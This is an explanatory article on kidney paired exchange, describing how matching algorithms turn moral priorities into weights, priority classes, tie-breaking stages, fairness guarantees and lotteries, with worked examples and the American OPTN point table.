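# Encoding moral preferences into allocation algorithms: kidney exchange and related matching

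## Kidney exchange and the choices its algorithm makes

Kidney exchange lets patients with willing but incompatible living donors trade donors with one another. Usually, a relative or friend offers a kidney to a patient whose kidneys have failed, but tests show that the patient's immune system would attack it. Another patient and donor, perhaps at another hospital, have the same problem. If each donor is compatible with the other's patient, the donors can swap and both patients get a transplant. Doctors in South Korea organised the first such swaps in 1991. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands now use algorithms to arrange them.

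Such an algorithm needs an objective, a quantity to maximize. The objective determines which patients get a kidney in a given round and which keep waiting, so it sets a moral priority even if its designers were thinking only about efficiency. Counting every transplant equally is also a moral priority. Software that routes donated food or ranks patients in a pandemic raises the same issue, but in kidney exchange there are few enough steps between a moral judgement and the formula to follow them all.

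### Why a willing donor may not be enough

Blood type rules out many donors. Type A blood cells carry one marker, type B cells another, AB cells both and O cells neither. The immune system attacks markers that the body's own cells lack, so an O kidney can go to a patient of any blood type. An A kidney can go to an A or AB patient, a B kidney to a B or AB patient, and an AB kidney only to an AB patient. This means AB patients can accept a kidney of any type, while O patients can accept only an O kidney.

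Antibodies are the other common obstacle. A pregnancy, a blood transfusion or an earlier transplant can leave a patient with antibodies against tissue markers that many other people carry. American doctors measure this with calculated panel-reactive antibody, roughly the percentage of donors whom the patient's antibodies exclude. A patient at 98% can accept about one donor in fifty, so a relative who volunteers is unlikely to be compatible. Exchange helps by giving the patient access to more donors. In 2024, 2.2% of adults who received a kidney through an exchange were at 98% or above, compared with 1.1% of all adults with a living donor, according to the official American transplant statistics (Lentine, Smith and colleagues, *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*).

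A patient whose donor is incompatible could simply wait for a kidney from someone who has died, but living donors' kidneys tend to last longer. Among recipients aged 65 or older, 79.8% of living donors' kidneys were still working after five years, against 66.1% of deceased donors'. (A recipient's death counts as a failure in both figures.)

### The waiting list and the exchange

Kidneys from deceased donors are offered to patients in ranked order. ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026) describes the American procedure. A regional organisation that recovers organs enters a kidney's details into a national computer system, which ranks possible recipients at many hospitals by priority. The first patient's surgical team quickly accepts or declines, and if they decline, the kidney is offered to the next patient. The order depends mainly on how long a patient's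 own kidneys have been failing, as Lentine and colleagues explain, and time on dialysis before joining the list can count.

In a kidney exchange, each paired donor gives a kidney only if their own patient receives one, so a patient's chances depend on what their donor can offer to strangers. High priority on the waiting list moves a patient towards the next suitable kidney, but high priority in an exchange does not help unless a workable set of swaps includes that patient's donor. A patient with low priority may do well because other patients need that donor's kidney to complete their swaps. The planner also has to compare whole sets of transplants, whereas the waiting list only has to rank patients for one organ.

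More than 90,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, according to *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026) from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a non-profit contractor to the national transplant network. In August 2026 HHS, the federal health department, put the number at nearly 100,000. Another figure, 143,982 adults in 2024, is larger because it includes everyone on the list at any point in the year and counts people twice if they registered at two hospitals. Of the adults who joined the list in 2019–2021, 28.2% were still waiting three years later and 6.7% had died. In the United Kingdom, 6,813 patients were on the active kidney list at the end of March 2026, up from 4,743 four years earlier, according to the national transplant authority (NHSBT, 2026).

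American surgeons transplanted 27,573 kidneys in 2025, of which 6,521 came from living donors. The official breakdown by type of donation runs to 2024, when exchanges accounted for 23.4% of 6,419 living-donor transplants. These roughly 1,500 operations made up about one in eighteen of all kidney transplants. The National Kidney Registry, which organises exchanges across many American hospitals, says it "facilitated" 1,744 transplants that year. This is more than the federal figure for all exchanges, so the registry is presumably counting more broadly.

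### From patients and donors to a graph

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard mathematical model. It starts with a compatibility graph, a diagram with one point for each pair of a patient and the donor who joined to help them. An arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give a kidney to the second pair's patient.

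A closed loop of arrows is a cycle. If pair 1 has an arrow to pair 2, pair 2 to pair 3 and pair 3 back to pair 1, then three transplants are possible, and each pair gives one kidney and receives one. A cycle meets the donors' condition on paper, but a donor could still back out once their own patient had a new kidney. Hospitals prevent this by doing all the operations in a cycle at the same time, two for each pair, so a cycle of three pairs needs six. Most exchanges therefore cap the length of a cycle at two, three or four pairs. Short cycles are also less risky, because one failed test just before surgery breaks the whole cycle. Late failures are common enough that Freedman and colleagues gave planned matches only a 50% chance of going ahead in their simulations.

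A donor who comes forward without a patient can start a chain. They give to the patient in one pair, that pair's donor gives to the next patient, and so on. Chains can be much longer than cycles because each patient can receive a kidney before their own donor gives one up. If a donor drops out halfway, the pairs further along don't get the kidneys they expected, but they still have a donor to trade with. One American chain in 2014 involved 70 people. In the model, a donor without a patient is paired with an imaginary patient who could accept a kidney from any pair but does not need one. This turns the chain into a loop, so the same code can handle chains and cycles.

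A matching is a set of cycles and chains in which no pair appears twice. Even a modest pool allows many matchings, and the algorithm searches for the best one by some standard.

### The integer program

The standard takes the form of numbers on the arrows. Each arrow $e$ has a weight $w_e$, which says how much that transplant adds to the objective, and the weight $w_c$ of a cycle or chain $c$ is the sum of the weights on its arrows. Write $C(L,K)$ for the list of all cycles of at most $L$ pairs and all chains up to length $K$. The exchange then solves this problem:

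$$\max \sum_{c \in C(L,K)} w_c \, x_c$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \,:\, v \in c} x_c \le 1 \quad \text{for every pair } v$$

$$x_c \in \{0,1\} \quad \text{for every } c \in C(L,K)$$

The variable $x_c$ is 1 if the exchange goes ahead with cycle or chain $c$ and 0 if it does not. The top line maximizes the total weight of the selected cycles and chains. The middle line allows each pair to be in at most one of them, because a donor has only one kidney to give. The last line requires each $x_c$ to be 0 or 1, so a fraction of a cycle or chain can't be selected. Mathematicians call this an integer program because the unknowns must be whole numbers.

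If every weight is 1, a cycle's weight is the number of transplants in it, and the program finds the matching that gives the most patients a transplant. Most working exchanges use unequal weights, which a committee sets. Freedman and colleagues describe the objective as utilitarian in both cases because it adds up benefits without regard to how they are distributed. Under this objective, a large enough gain to one patient can always outweigh another's loss.

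How hard the program is to solve depends on the cap. With a cap of two pairs and no chains, the task is to pick as many direct swaps as possible without using any pair twice. Computer scientists have had fast, exact methods for this since the 1960s. These methods improve a plan step by step, dropping some swaps and adding others, and when no such step remains, the plan is guaranteed to be the best possible. The problem is also easy with no cap, because the task is then to assign every patient one donor, and a patient assigned to their own donor does not take part in that round.

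Capping cycles at three or more pairs, as many real exchanges do, makes the problem NP-hard. No known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the pool's size, and it is also hard to find a plan guaranteed to be close to the best. The stepwise method fails when cycles can include three pairs, because a plan that no small rearrangement improves can still fall well short of one that regroups half the pool. There are also many more options to consider. If every donor in a pool of 300 pairs suited every other patient, there would be 44,850 possible two-pair cycles and about 8.9 million three-pair cycles.

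Real pools have far fewer arrows than that, and exchanges do get exact answers. The computer scientist David Abraham and colleagues built the first solver for large exchanges. Solvers of that type start with a small share of the cycles and add others only where they could raise the total. Freedman and colleagues see the difficulty of the calculation as one reason a moral decision is left to a computer. People can't decide by hand who deserves a kidney before a computer runs the calculation, because who can receive one depends on the result.

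### Three pairs and two kidneys

A solver can stop as soon as it finds a matching with the highest possible score. Often several matchings share that score. The same paper gives an example with a pool of three pairs. In pair 1, the patient has blood type A and the donor has type B. In pairs 2 and 3, the patient has type B and the donor has type A.

Pair 1's donor could give to either of the B patients, and either of the A donors could give to pair 1's patient. Pairs 2 and 3 cannot help each other, because their donors are both A and their patients both B. So the graph has two cycles, one joining pairs 1 and 2 and the other joining pairs 1 and 3. With every weight equal to 1 the integer program shrinks to

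$$\max \; 2x_{12} + 2x_{13} \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{12} + x_{13} \le 1, \quad x_{12}, x_{13} \in \{0,1\}.$$

The best total is 2, and either cycle reaches it. The patient in pair 1 gets a kidney either way. The other kidney goes to one of the two B patients, but the objective doesn't determine which. The choice depends on details of the solver, which could be as arbitrary as the order of the input records.

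Suppose one B patient is 30 and the other 70, or one has been waiting for five years and the other for five weeks. The program doesn't include these facts, so they don't affect the result. A solver that always keeps the first solution it finds is still not neutral between the two patients, because one is certain to be chosen and the other has no chance. A coin toss would give them equal chances. The people running the exchange can toss a coin or write down a reason for preferring one patient. If they do neither, the choice depends on incidental details of how the solver was programmed.

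### Who is hard to match

The B patient who is not chosen stays in the pool and needs only another pair like pair 1 to join. Other patients have much worse prospects. Researchers sort pairs into four classes by blood type. The table gives the patient's type first and the donor's second.

| Class | Patient–donor types |
|---|---|
| Overdemanded | A–O, B–O, AB–O, AB–A, AB–B |
| Underdemanded | O–A, O–B, O–AB, A–AB, B–AB |
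| Self-demanded | O–O, A–A, B–B, AB–AB |
| Reciprocally demanded | A–B, B–A |

An underdemanded pair needs a kidney that many others could use and offers one that few can. Blood types can be placed on three levels, with O at the bottom, A and B in the middle and AB at the top. A kidney can go only to a patient on its own level or higher. An underdemanded pair's donor is on a higher level than its patient, so each such pair moves a cycle up. The cycle must return to the level where it started, and only an overdemanded pair, whose donor is on a lower level than its patient, can bring it back down. Underdemanded pairs therefore can never form a cycle among themselves, however many there are.

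Overdemanded pairs are scarce because their donors have blood types compatible with their own patients, so most of these pairs never need an exchange. They join when the patient's antibodies rule out a direct transplant, or occasionally in the hope of a better match. Blood-type incompatibility alone is enough to bring underdemanded pairs into the exchange, where they accumulate.

Patients with type O cannot rely on the waiting list to make up for this. They are 53.0% of adult candidates in the United States. In 2024 they received deceased donors' kidneys at a rate of 19.4 transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting, compared with 43.7 for AB patients, according to Lentine and colleagues.

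### The moral considerations behind the weights

A second example from Freedman and colleagues shows who can lose out when there is no tie. The pool holds one overdemanded pair, with an AB patient and an O donor, and three underdemanded pairs (patient's type first): O–A, A–AB and O–AB. The O donor's kidney can start a cycle of three through the O–A and A–AB pairs, or a swap of two with the O–AB pair. A program that maximises the number of transplants must select the cycle of three. The O–AB patient, who has the hardest blood type to match and a donor whose type suits the fewest patients, then goes without a kidney.

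The argument for that result is that it maximizes total benefit. Three transplants do more good than two, and the same reasoning supports giving more weight to transplants that are likely to add more years of life. The O–AB patient could reply that, unlike the others, they may not get another chance. This reply relies on giving priority to patients who are worse off or hardest to match, which would also favor those with high antibody levels and those who have waited longest. These are not always the same patients, since a very sick patient may have a donor who is in high demand.

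A patient may also have a claim to priority based on personal characteristics rather than place in the pool. American exchange policy has given weight to whether a patient once donated an organ. When Freedman and colleagues asked the public what an allocation policy ought to consider, some people named drinking and drug use, children or other dependents, or a criminal record, and most named age. A 30-year-old will probably get more years from a kidney than a 70-year-old, and has also lived fewer years. A weight that favours the younger patient could be based on either fact, or on a plain preference for the young.

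## How a moral priority is written into a matching algorithm

A reason for favouring a patient affects a matching only once someone has turned it into a number, a ranking, a constraint or a probability. Two exchanges that want to favour the same patient can choose different matchings because they expressed the preference in different forms.

The pool with a single O donor is small enough to work through in each form. Sam, an AB patient, brought that donor. Sam's pair can either join a three-way cycle with Ruth's pair (O patient, A donor) and Tom's pair (A patient, AB donor), or swap with Nora's pair (O patient, AB donor). Sam gets a kidney either way, so the choice is between transplants for Ruth and Tom and a transplant for Nora.

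### Adding up weights

Suppose each patient has a weight. Sam's weight counts towards both options and cancels out, so the program selects the swap whenever

$$w_{\text{Nora}} > w_{\text{Ruth}} + w_{\text{Tom}}.$$

If all the weights are 1, Ruth and Tom get kidneys. If Nora's weight is 3 and the others stay at 1, the swap that includes her scores 4 and the alternative scores 3, so the exchange carries out two transplants instead of three. It loses a transplant this way whenever Nora's weight is greater than Ruth's and Tom's combined.

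Adding up weights therefore fixes how many transplants for some patients outweigh one for another. A committee that sets Nora's weight at 3 may only have meant that she should come before Ruth if only one of them could get a kidney. A weight of 1.5 would express that just as well, but at 1.5 the algorithm chooses Ruth and Tom together over Nora, while at 3 it chooses Nora. Both weights rank the patients in the same order, so agreeing on a ranking doesn't settle who gets a transplant.

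Extra weight often goes to patients whose antibodies rule out most donors. In *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange*, Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2014) call a patient highly sensitized if antibodies exclude more than a set share of donors, in practice 80% or higher. Their weighted rule multiplies the weight of every arrow that ends at such a patient by $1+\gamma$. If Nora is the only highly sensitized patient of the four, the swap scores $2+\gamma$ and the cycle of three scores 3, so she gets the kidney once $\gamma$ exceeds 1. In a bigger pool, a smaller bonus can still reduce the number of transplants, because bonuses add up. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, nine transplants that include three highly sensitized patients score 10.5 and beat ten transplants that include none.

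### Strict priority classes

In *Pairwise Kidney Exchange* (2005), the economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver proposed using a ranking instead of a sum. Their priority matching matches as many patients as possible from the first class, then as many as possible from the second without dropping any from the first, and so on. In their version each class held one patient, so the pool formed a single ranked list. The algorithm goes down the list and keeps each patient if some set of swaps can include that patient along with everyone it has already kept.

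Roth, Sönmez and Ünver designed the priority mechanism for direct swaps, because hospitals in New England could not then manage more than four operations at once. When only swaps are allowed, strict priority does not reduce the number of transplants, because fitting in a high-priority patient leaves at most one other patient without a partner. The three also proved that patients cannot improve their chances by holding back a willing donor or by turning down kidneys they could accept.

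When three-way cycles are allowed, strict priority can reduce the total number of transplants. If Nora is in the top class and the others are below her, the exchange must make the swap and lose a transplant. It would have to do the same if twenty patients stood in place of Ruth and Tom. In a pool of $n$ pairs, strict priority for one class is equivalent to giving its members a weight of $n$ and everyone else a weight of 1, because all the patients outside the class together then weigh less than one member. Strict priority is easier to defend if patients in the top class will die within weeks without a transplant than if they have waited five years and the next class four.

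An exchange could keep the guarantee by allowing only swaps, but it would give up far more matches. In *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) built 25 pools of 200 pairs from the records of the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation, an American exchange. The best plan covered an average of 35 patients with swaps alone and 47 when cycles of three were also allowed.

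### Tie-breaking in two stages

Priority can also come second to the number of transplants. Freedman and colleagues do this by solving the integer program twice. The first stage ignores everything about the patients except compatibility and finds the largest possible number of transplants, $Q$:

$$Q = \max \sum_{c \in C(L,K)} |c| \, x_c$$

Here $|c|$ is the number of patients who get a kidney in cycle or chain $c$, and the constraints are those of the basic program. The second stage keeps them, adds one more, and maximizes the priority weights $w_v$ of the patients:

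$$\max \sum_{c \in C(L,K)} \Big[ \sum_{v \in c} w_v \Big] x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \in C(L,K)} |c| \, x_c \ge Q$$

No plan can exceed $Q$ transplants, so the added constraint leaves only the plans with exactly $Q$. In Nora's pool, $Q$ is 3 and only the cycle of three reaches it, so Ruth and Tom get the kidneys however high Nora's weight is. The weights do matter in the earlier tie between two B patients. Both swaps meet the constraint, so the second stage always chooses the one that gives the kidney to the B patient with the higher weight.

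The moral commitment is that no difference between patients, however large, justifies losing a transplant. Freedman and colleagues adopted this priority for a narrower reason. They had inferred their weights from a survey in which people chose between one patient and another, and no respondent had judged whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another. Adding up the weights would have meant deciding that question without evidence.

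Even when weights only break ties between plans with the same number of transplants, the second stage still adds them up. Suppose two plans each give two transplants, one to patients with weights of 1 and 0.1, the other to two patients with weights of 0.6. The second stage selects the second plan because its total is 1.2 rather than 1.1, whereas a strict priority rule would select the first because it includes the top-ranked patient. Tie-breaking ensures that priorities never reduce the number of transplants, but it leaves open how to weigh patients' priorities against one another.

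Tie-breaking also affects more people than its name suggests. Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching twenty times, with and without priorities to break ties. The algorithm matched about 61.7% of pairs in both versions, but with tie-breaking it matched pairs with the most favoured kind of patient nearly twice as often as pairs with the least favoured. The totals could have differed, because each day's choice of matches changes who is left in the pool.

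An exchange that finds the rule too rigid can loosen it by a fixed amount. *Individual Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs* (Farnadi, St-Arnaud and colleagues, 2021) defined a relaxed set of plans that fall at most $t$ transplants short of the best. Replacing $Q$ with $Q-1$ in the second stage readmits Nora's swap, and the weights then determine which plan is chosen. The pool can lose at most one transplant in that round, however many patients have high weights.

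### Guarantees for hard-to-match patients

Authorities may want to protect a group without assigning a weight to each member. Dickerson and colleagues propose a rule for this with one parameter, $\alpha$, between 0 and 1. The algorithm first finds the largest number of highly sensitized patients that any matching could include. Then, among the matchings that include at least a share $\alpha$ of that number, it picks the one with the greatest total benefit. In Nora's pool the largest number is one, and a matching can only include a whole number of patients, so any $\alpha$ above zero requires the swap.

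The usual measure of what such a rule costs is the price of fairness, the share of total benefit that an exchange loses by following it. If $u$ is total benefit, $M^*$ the matching that maximizes it and $M_f$ the matching under the fairness rule, then

$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{u(M^*) - u(M_f)}{u(M^*)}.$$

For Nora's swap, this is $(3-2)/3$, or one third. The measure uses the utilitarian total as its baseline, so it shows the size of the loss but does not show whether Nora's claim justified that loss.

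Dickerson and colleagues proved that, in a standard theoretical model, the price of fairness (the fraction of transplants lost to the fairness rule) is at most 2/33, about 6%, as the pool grows without limit. With American blood-type frequencies, the bound is about 1.5%. Pairs in the model have random blood types, and a donor with a suitable blood type still fails the tissue test with a fixed probability, which is higher for highly sensitized patients. The proof assumes the strictest fairness rule, $\alpha = 1$, and an exchange that uses cycles of up to three pairs and no chains.

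The proof depends on pairs like Nora's. In a very large pool, the best matching already covers almost all pairs outside the underdemanded class. Within that class, most highly sensitized patients can replace an easier-to-match patient whose pair has the same blood types, with almost no loss of transplants. The exception is the O–AB pairs, which the best matching leaves out. Including one reduces the total by one transplant, for example by breaking up a cycle of three, as Nora's swap does. The overall loss stays small because O–AB pairs with highly sensitized patients are rare.

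Real pools differ from the model. The proof assumes that more than 60% of patients are not highly sensitized, but in the UNOS exchange roughly 60% were highly sensitized, compared with 17% of adults on the waiting list for deceased donors' kidneys. The model also assumes a fixed chance of compatibility, which gives every patient more possible partners as the pool grows, but a patient who can accept one donor in fifty has few possible partners in a pool of 200. In UNOS data, Dickerson and colleagues found that the price of fairness was often far from zero.

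In *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange*, McElfresh and Dickerson (2017) added donors without a patient to the theoretical model. They found that the price of fairness stays within the old bound and falls to zero once there is more than one such donor for every eight pairs. They also showed how badly the same rules can do in unfavorable pools. If cycles can include up to $L$ pairs, one swap with a highly sensitized patient can displace a full cycle, for a price of $(L-2)/L$. Nora's pool is the case $L=3$. With chains of up to $R$ transplants, the price can reach $(R-1)/R$. For a cap of 20 this is 95%, because one patient gets a kidney in place of twenty others.

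Extra weight has a similar worst case. A bonus of $\gamma = 4$ makes one highly sensitized patient count as much as five others, so that patient can displace a chain of up to five transplants, a loss of up to 4/5. In general, the fraction of transplants lost can reach $\gamma/(\gamma+1)$ if nothing limits the length of chains.

### Limiting what a guarantee can cost

McElfresh and Dickerson's remedy is a rule that favours highly sensitized patients until the cost gets too high and then goes back to maximizing the total. Write $u_H$ for the total benefit to highly sensitized patients and $u_L$ for the total benefit to everyone else. The rule scores a matching as

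$$u_\Delta = \begin{cases} u_L + u_H - \Delta & \text{if } u_L - u_H > \Delta \\ 2u_H & \text{if } |u_L - u_H| \le \Delta \\ u_L + u_H + \Delta & \text{if } u_H - u_L > \Delta \end{cases}$$

When the two groups' totals are within $\Delta$ of each other, the rule ranks matchings by the benefit to highly sensitized patients and uses the benefit to the others to break ties. When the gap is wider, it ranks them by total benefit. The terms with $\Delta$ connect the pieces of the formula so that a tiny change in a matching can't make its score jump.

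In Nora's pool, the swap benefits one patient in each group and scores 2. The cycle of three benefits three ordinary patients and no highly sensitized ones, so it scores $3-\Delta$ for any $\Delta$ below 3. The swap therefore wins, and Nora gets the kidney, once $\Delta$ exceeds 1. A policymaker can read $\Delta$ roughly as a limit on how many transplants to give up for the priority group. With two groups, the price of fairness cannot exceed $2\Delta/u(M^*)$, so setting $\Delta$ at 10% of the best total limits the loss to 20% of that total.

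McElfresh and Dickerson compared this rule with the guarantee and the bonus on 314 real UNOS match runs from 2010 to 2016. They allowed cycles of up to three pairs, varied the cap on chains from 0 to 20, and varied the chance that a planned transplant would go ahead from 10% to 100%. Even at the weakest settings tested ($\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$), the guarantee and the bonus caused large losses for the pool in some match runs, and the guarantee's largest loss grew steadily as transplants became less likely to go ahead. The hybrid rule stayed within its 20% limit, but in its worst cases, when transplants were unlikely to go ahead, it gave highly sensitized patients nothing. Policymakers therefore have to choose between guaranteeing a minimum for these patients and limiting the loss for the pool.

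The chance of failure matters because reaching a highly sensitized patient often takes a longer, and so riskier, cycle or chain. In Nora's pool, however, the chance of failure favours her because she is in the two-way swap rather than the cycle of three. If each transplant goes ahead with probability $p$, and one failure stops the whole cycle, the cycle of three yields $3p^3$ transplants on average and the swap yields $2p^2$. The swap yields more whenever $p$ is below two thirds. When $p$ is 0.5, it yields 0.5 transplants against 0.375, so an exchange that maximized only the expected total would choose the swap, and Nora would be matched.

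That calculation assumes there is no fallback. *Fairness-Aware Kidney Exchange and Kidney Paired Donation* (Zhang, Dai and Li, 2025) describes programs that look for a smaller exchange among the remaining pairs when part of a plan fails. If Tom dropped out, blood types would still allow Sam and Ruth to swap, which makes the cycle of three worth more than $3p^3$. Technical assumptions about failure can therefore decide a case that looks purely moral.

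### Lotteries

A lottery over matching plans gives each patient a probability of receiving a kidney, whereas the other rules either select a patient or do not. If the plans are tied for the best score, using a lottery does not lower the score. Farnadi and colleagues first list every plan that reaches the best score and then assign each plan a probability. A patient's chance of receiving a kidney is the sum of the probabilities of the plans that include them.

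They illustrate this with a small pool in which three plans tie at three transplants each. With the pairs renumbered, plan 1 covers pairs 1, 2 and 3, plan 2 covers pairs 2, 3 and 4, and plan 3 covers pairs 3, 4 and 5. The third row below gives the probabilities from their example, and the other rows show what would result from other ways of choosing.

| How the exchange chooses | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 |
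|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always plan 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each plan equally likely | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Plans 1, 2 and 3 at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A coin toss between plans 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Choosing each plan with equal probability can still give patients unequal chances of a kidney, because some patients appear in more plans than others. Here the patients' chances are most even when the exchange never uses plan 2. Pair 3 is in every plan, so its patient is certain to get a kidney whichever plan the exchange chooses.

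Listing all the tied plans takes a lot of computation even when the exchange allows only swaps, so Farnadi and colleagues had to write a specialised search. Chang and colleagues avoid the full list by generating plans only when they would improve the lottery. This took about ten seconds on a laptop for a pool of 200 pairs and 10 donors without a patient.

A lottery among the best plans does nothing for Nora, who is not in the best plan. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2022) argue that an exchange should not shut such a patient out completely, and they study lotteries over all feasible plans, including those with fewer transplants. An exchange then needs some measure of how fair a set of chances is, and the measures disagree. Chang and colleagues work through a pool with the same shape as Nora's:

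| What the lottery maximizes | Nora's chance | Ruth's and Tom's chance | Expected transplants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of transplants | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Product of all patients' chances | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2.67 |
| The lowest chance | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 |

The product rule, known as Nash social welfare, gives some weight to the number of patients on each side. If $x$ is the chance of the cycle of three, the product of the four chances is $x^2(1-x)$, which is highest at $x = 2/3$. With $k$ patients on one side and Nora on the other, the best $x$ is $k/(k+1)$, so each side's chance is in proportion to its size. Maximizing the lowest chance ignores these numbers, so Nora has a one-in-two chance whether she is against two patients or twenty. In her own pool, the expected loss is one ninth of the total under the product rule, one sixth under the rule that maximizes the lowest chance, and one third if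 she always gets the kidney.

When an exchange allows only swaps and always carries out as many as possible, one lottery is best by all of these measures. For any $k$, the $k$ lowest chances among patients add up to at least as much as under any other lottery. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver proved this in their 2005 paper, and Chang and colleagues extended it to swaps with weights. Once three-way cycles are possible, an exchange has to choose a measure, which is another moral decision.

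Chang and colleagues also show that any patient who belongs to some cycle of two or three pairs can be included in a plan with at most three fewer transplants than the best plan. In the worst case, the patient's only cycle needs two pairs that the best plan uses in two separate cycles of three. Breaking both cycles loses six transplants, and the new cycle restores three. In about half of their 25 pools, every such patient could be given some chance of inclusion by giving up a single transplant.

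Their tests with real compatibility data suggest that lotteries are worth having even when they sacrifice no transplants. They compared an ordinary solver with a lottery that raises the lowest chances first. Pairs that the solver almost never selected had about a one-in-five chance of selection under the lottery. They then treated the 25 pools as monthly arrivals and used official American weights, with the lottery choosing only among plans with the highest total weight. The number of patients matched stayed at about 1,531. Their average wait fell from 2.94 months to 2.80, and the wait that one in ten exceeded fell from 8.0 months to 7.5.

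Shuffling the order of the program's variables and constraints before each run shortened waits by the same amount. This is probably because, without shuffling, the solver can pass over the same pair month after month due to its place in the input. The mean wait fell by about four days, counting only patients who were eventually matched. But shuffling takes almost no effort, so an exchange has little reason to leave ties to its solver.

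### Equal chances between groups

Probabilities also make it possible to state a rule against discrimination. Women who have given birth are more likely to be highly sensitized, so they are harder to match than men. Equalizing the overall rates for women and men would help them, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it could put highly sensitized men at a disadvantage. They propose comparing like with like. Within each level of sensitization, the average chance of a kidney should be nearly the same for each protected group:

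$$\left| \frac{1}{|V_{0j}|}\sum_{v \in V_{0j}} \pi_v - \frac{1}{|V_{1j}|}\sum_{v \in V_{1j}} \pi_v \right| \le l_j \quad \text{for every level } j$$

Here $\pi_v$ is a patient's chance of being selected, $V_{0j}$ and $V_{1j}$ are the two groups' members at sensitization level $j$, and $l_j$ is the largest difference allowed.

The simulations used pools of 80 white and 20 non-white pairs, with blood types drawn at different rates for the two groups. The strong version of the rule sets $l_j$ at 0.5 divided by the size of the larger group, and the weak version divides by the size of the smaller group. With eight white and two non-white patients at the highest level, the strong version allows a gap of about 6 percentage points and the weak version allows 25. The strong version reduced total benefit by 6.3% and the weak version by 0.7%, partly because the weak version requires so little when a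 group is small. In very large pools with realistic blood types, the calculated loss from the rule is below 1%.

The rule contains a moral judgement about which disadvantages to correct. In the simulation, non-white patients more often have type O or type B blood, and the rule makes up for any effect this has on their average chances. It does not correct for antibodies, since it compares patients only with others at the same antibody level. Women who are highly sensitized because of a pregnancy have the same average chance as highly sensitized men, but women as a whole can still do worse than men. The rule also constrains only averages, so two patients in the same group can have very different chances. *Fairness Without Discrimination*, a recent paper on kidney exchange, objects to group rules in general for the same reason, and proposes a model meant to even out individual outcomes with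 less computation than earlier methods need.

### Reserving part of the supply

All these rules put competing claims into one objective or one lottery. Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez suggested dividing the supply instead, in work on rationing ventilators and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a reserve system, an authority splits the stock into categories and gives each category its own order of priority. One part might go to the patients most likely to survive, another to health workers and a third to people from disadvantaged areas. The authority has to decide what share of the stock to give each aim, which people may find easier to discuss than how many points being a nurse is worth compared with a better prognosis.

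The result depends on the order in which the authority fills the categories as well as on their shares, because a patient may qualify in more than one category. That order is as much a moral choice as the size of the reserve, and it is much easier to overlook. Suppose there are four ventilators, two reserved for health workers and two open to everyone in order of medical priority. Of the six patients, the first two in priority order are health workers, the next two are not, and the last two are. If the authority fills the reserved places first, the top two health workers take them and the open places go to the two patients who are not health workers. If it fills the open places first, the top two health workers take those, the other two health workers take the reserved places, and all four ventilators go to health workers.

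Kidney exchange does not fit this scheme well. Ventilators are interchangeable, but a kidney suits only some patients, and most donors in an exchange give only if their own patient receives one. An authority can't set aside a fifth of the kidneys before it knows which cycles are possible. The closest equivalent for paired donors is the minimum share $\alpha$ for highly sensitized patients, with the drawbacks that McElfresh and Dickerson found. Donors who come without a patient don't require a kidney in return, so an exchange could reserve some of them to start chains that include a patient like Nora.

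## How transplant authorities set their priority rules

Committees choose the weights for working exchanges by proposing values, testing them on old records, inviting comments and sending the result to a board for approval. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) does this. It writes the national rules for sharing organs and runs its own kidney exchange. Other American exchanges, including the National Kidney Registry, do not have to follow its priorities.

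### The American point table

Every possible transplant in the OPTN exchange starts with 100 points and earns more for features of the patient, the patient's own donor and the match. The algorithm selects the set of exchanges with the highest total, a plain weighted sum, with no first stage to protect the number of transplants. The values below come from the policy text of OPTN (2024). OPTN's *Policies* (2025), a log of amendments up to November 2025, lists no changes to them.

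| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Every match | 100 |
| Each day since the patient registered | 0.07 |
| Patient's blood type: O / B / A / AB | 100 / 50 / 25 / 0 |
| Blood type of the patient's own donor: AB / A / B / O | 500 / 250 / 100 / 0 |
| Antibodies exclude under 20% of donors | 0 |
| 20–79% | 5, rising to 75 |
| 80–84% / 85–89% / 90–94% | 125 / 200 / 300 |
| 95% / 96% / 97% | 500 / 700 / 900 |
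| 98% / 99% / 100% | 1,250 / 1,500 / 2,000 |
| Patient was under 18 at registration | 100 |
| Patient once donated an organ | 150 |
| An earlier blood test showed that this patient could accept this donor | 75 |
| The same hospital registered both | 75 |
| No mismatch on the main tissue markers | 10 |
| Patient's donor has already given, but the patient got no kidney | 1,000,000 |

Most of the points go to patients who are hard to match. Adults get no points for their age or for the number of years a transplant would add to their lives.

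In the pool with Sam's O donor, the table determines whether priority goes to Nora or to Ruth and Tom. Suppose Nora registered two years ago and her antibodies exclude 96% of donors, while Ruth and Tom joined more recently and have no antibodies.

| | Nora (O, donor AB) | Ruth (O, donor A) | Tom (A, donor AB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Days registered | 730 days: 51.1 | 200 days: 14 | 100 days: 7 |
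| Patient's blood type | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Own donor's blood type | 500 | 250 | 500 |
| Antibodies | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,451.1 | 464 | 632 |

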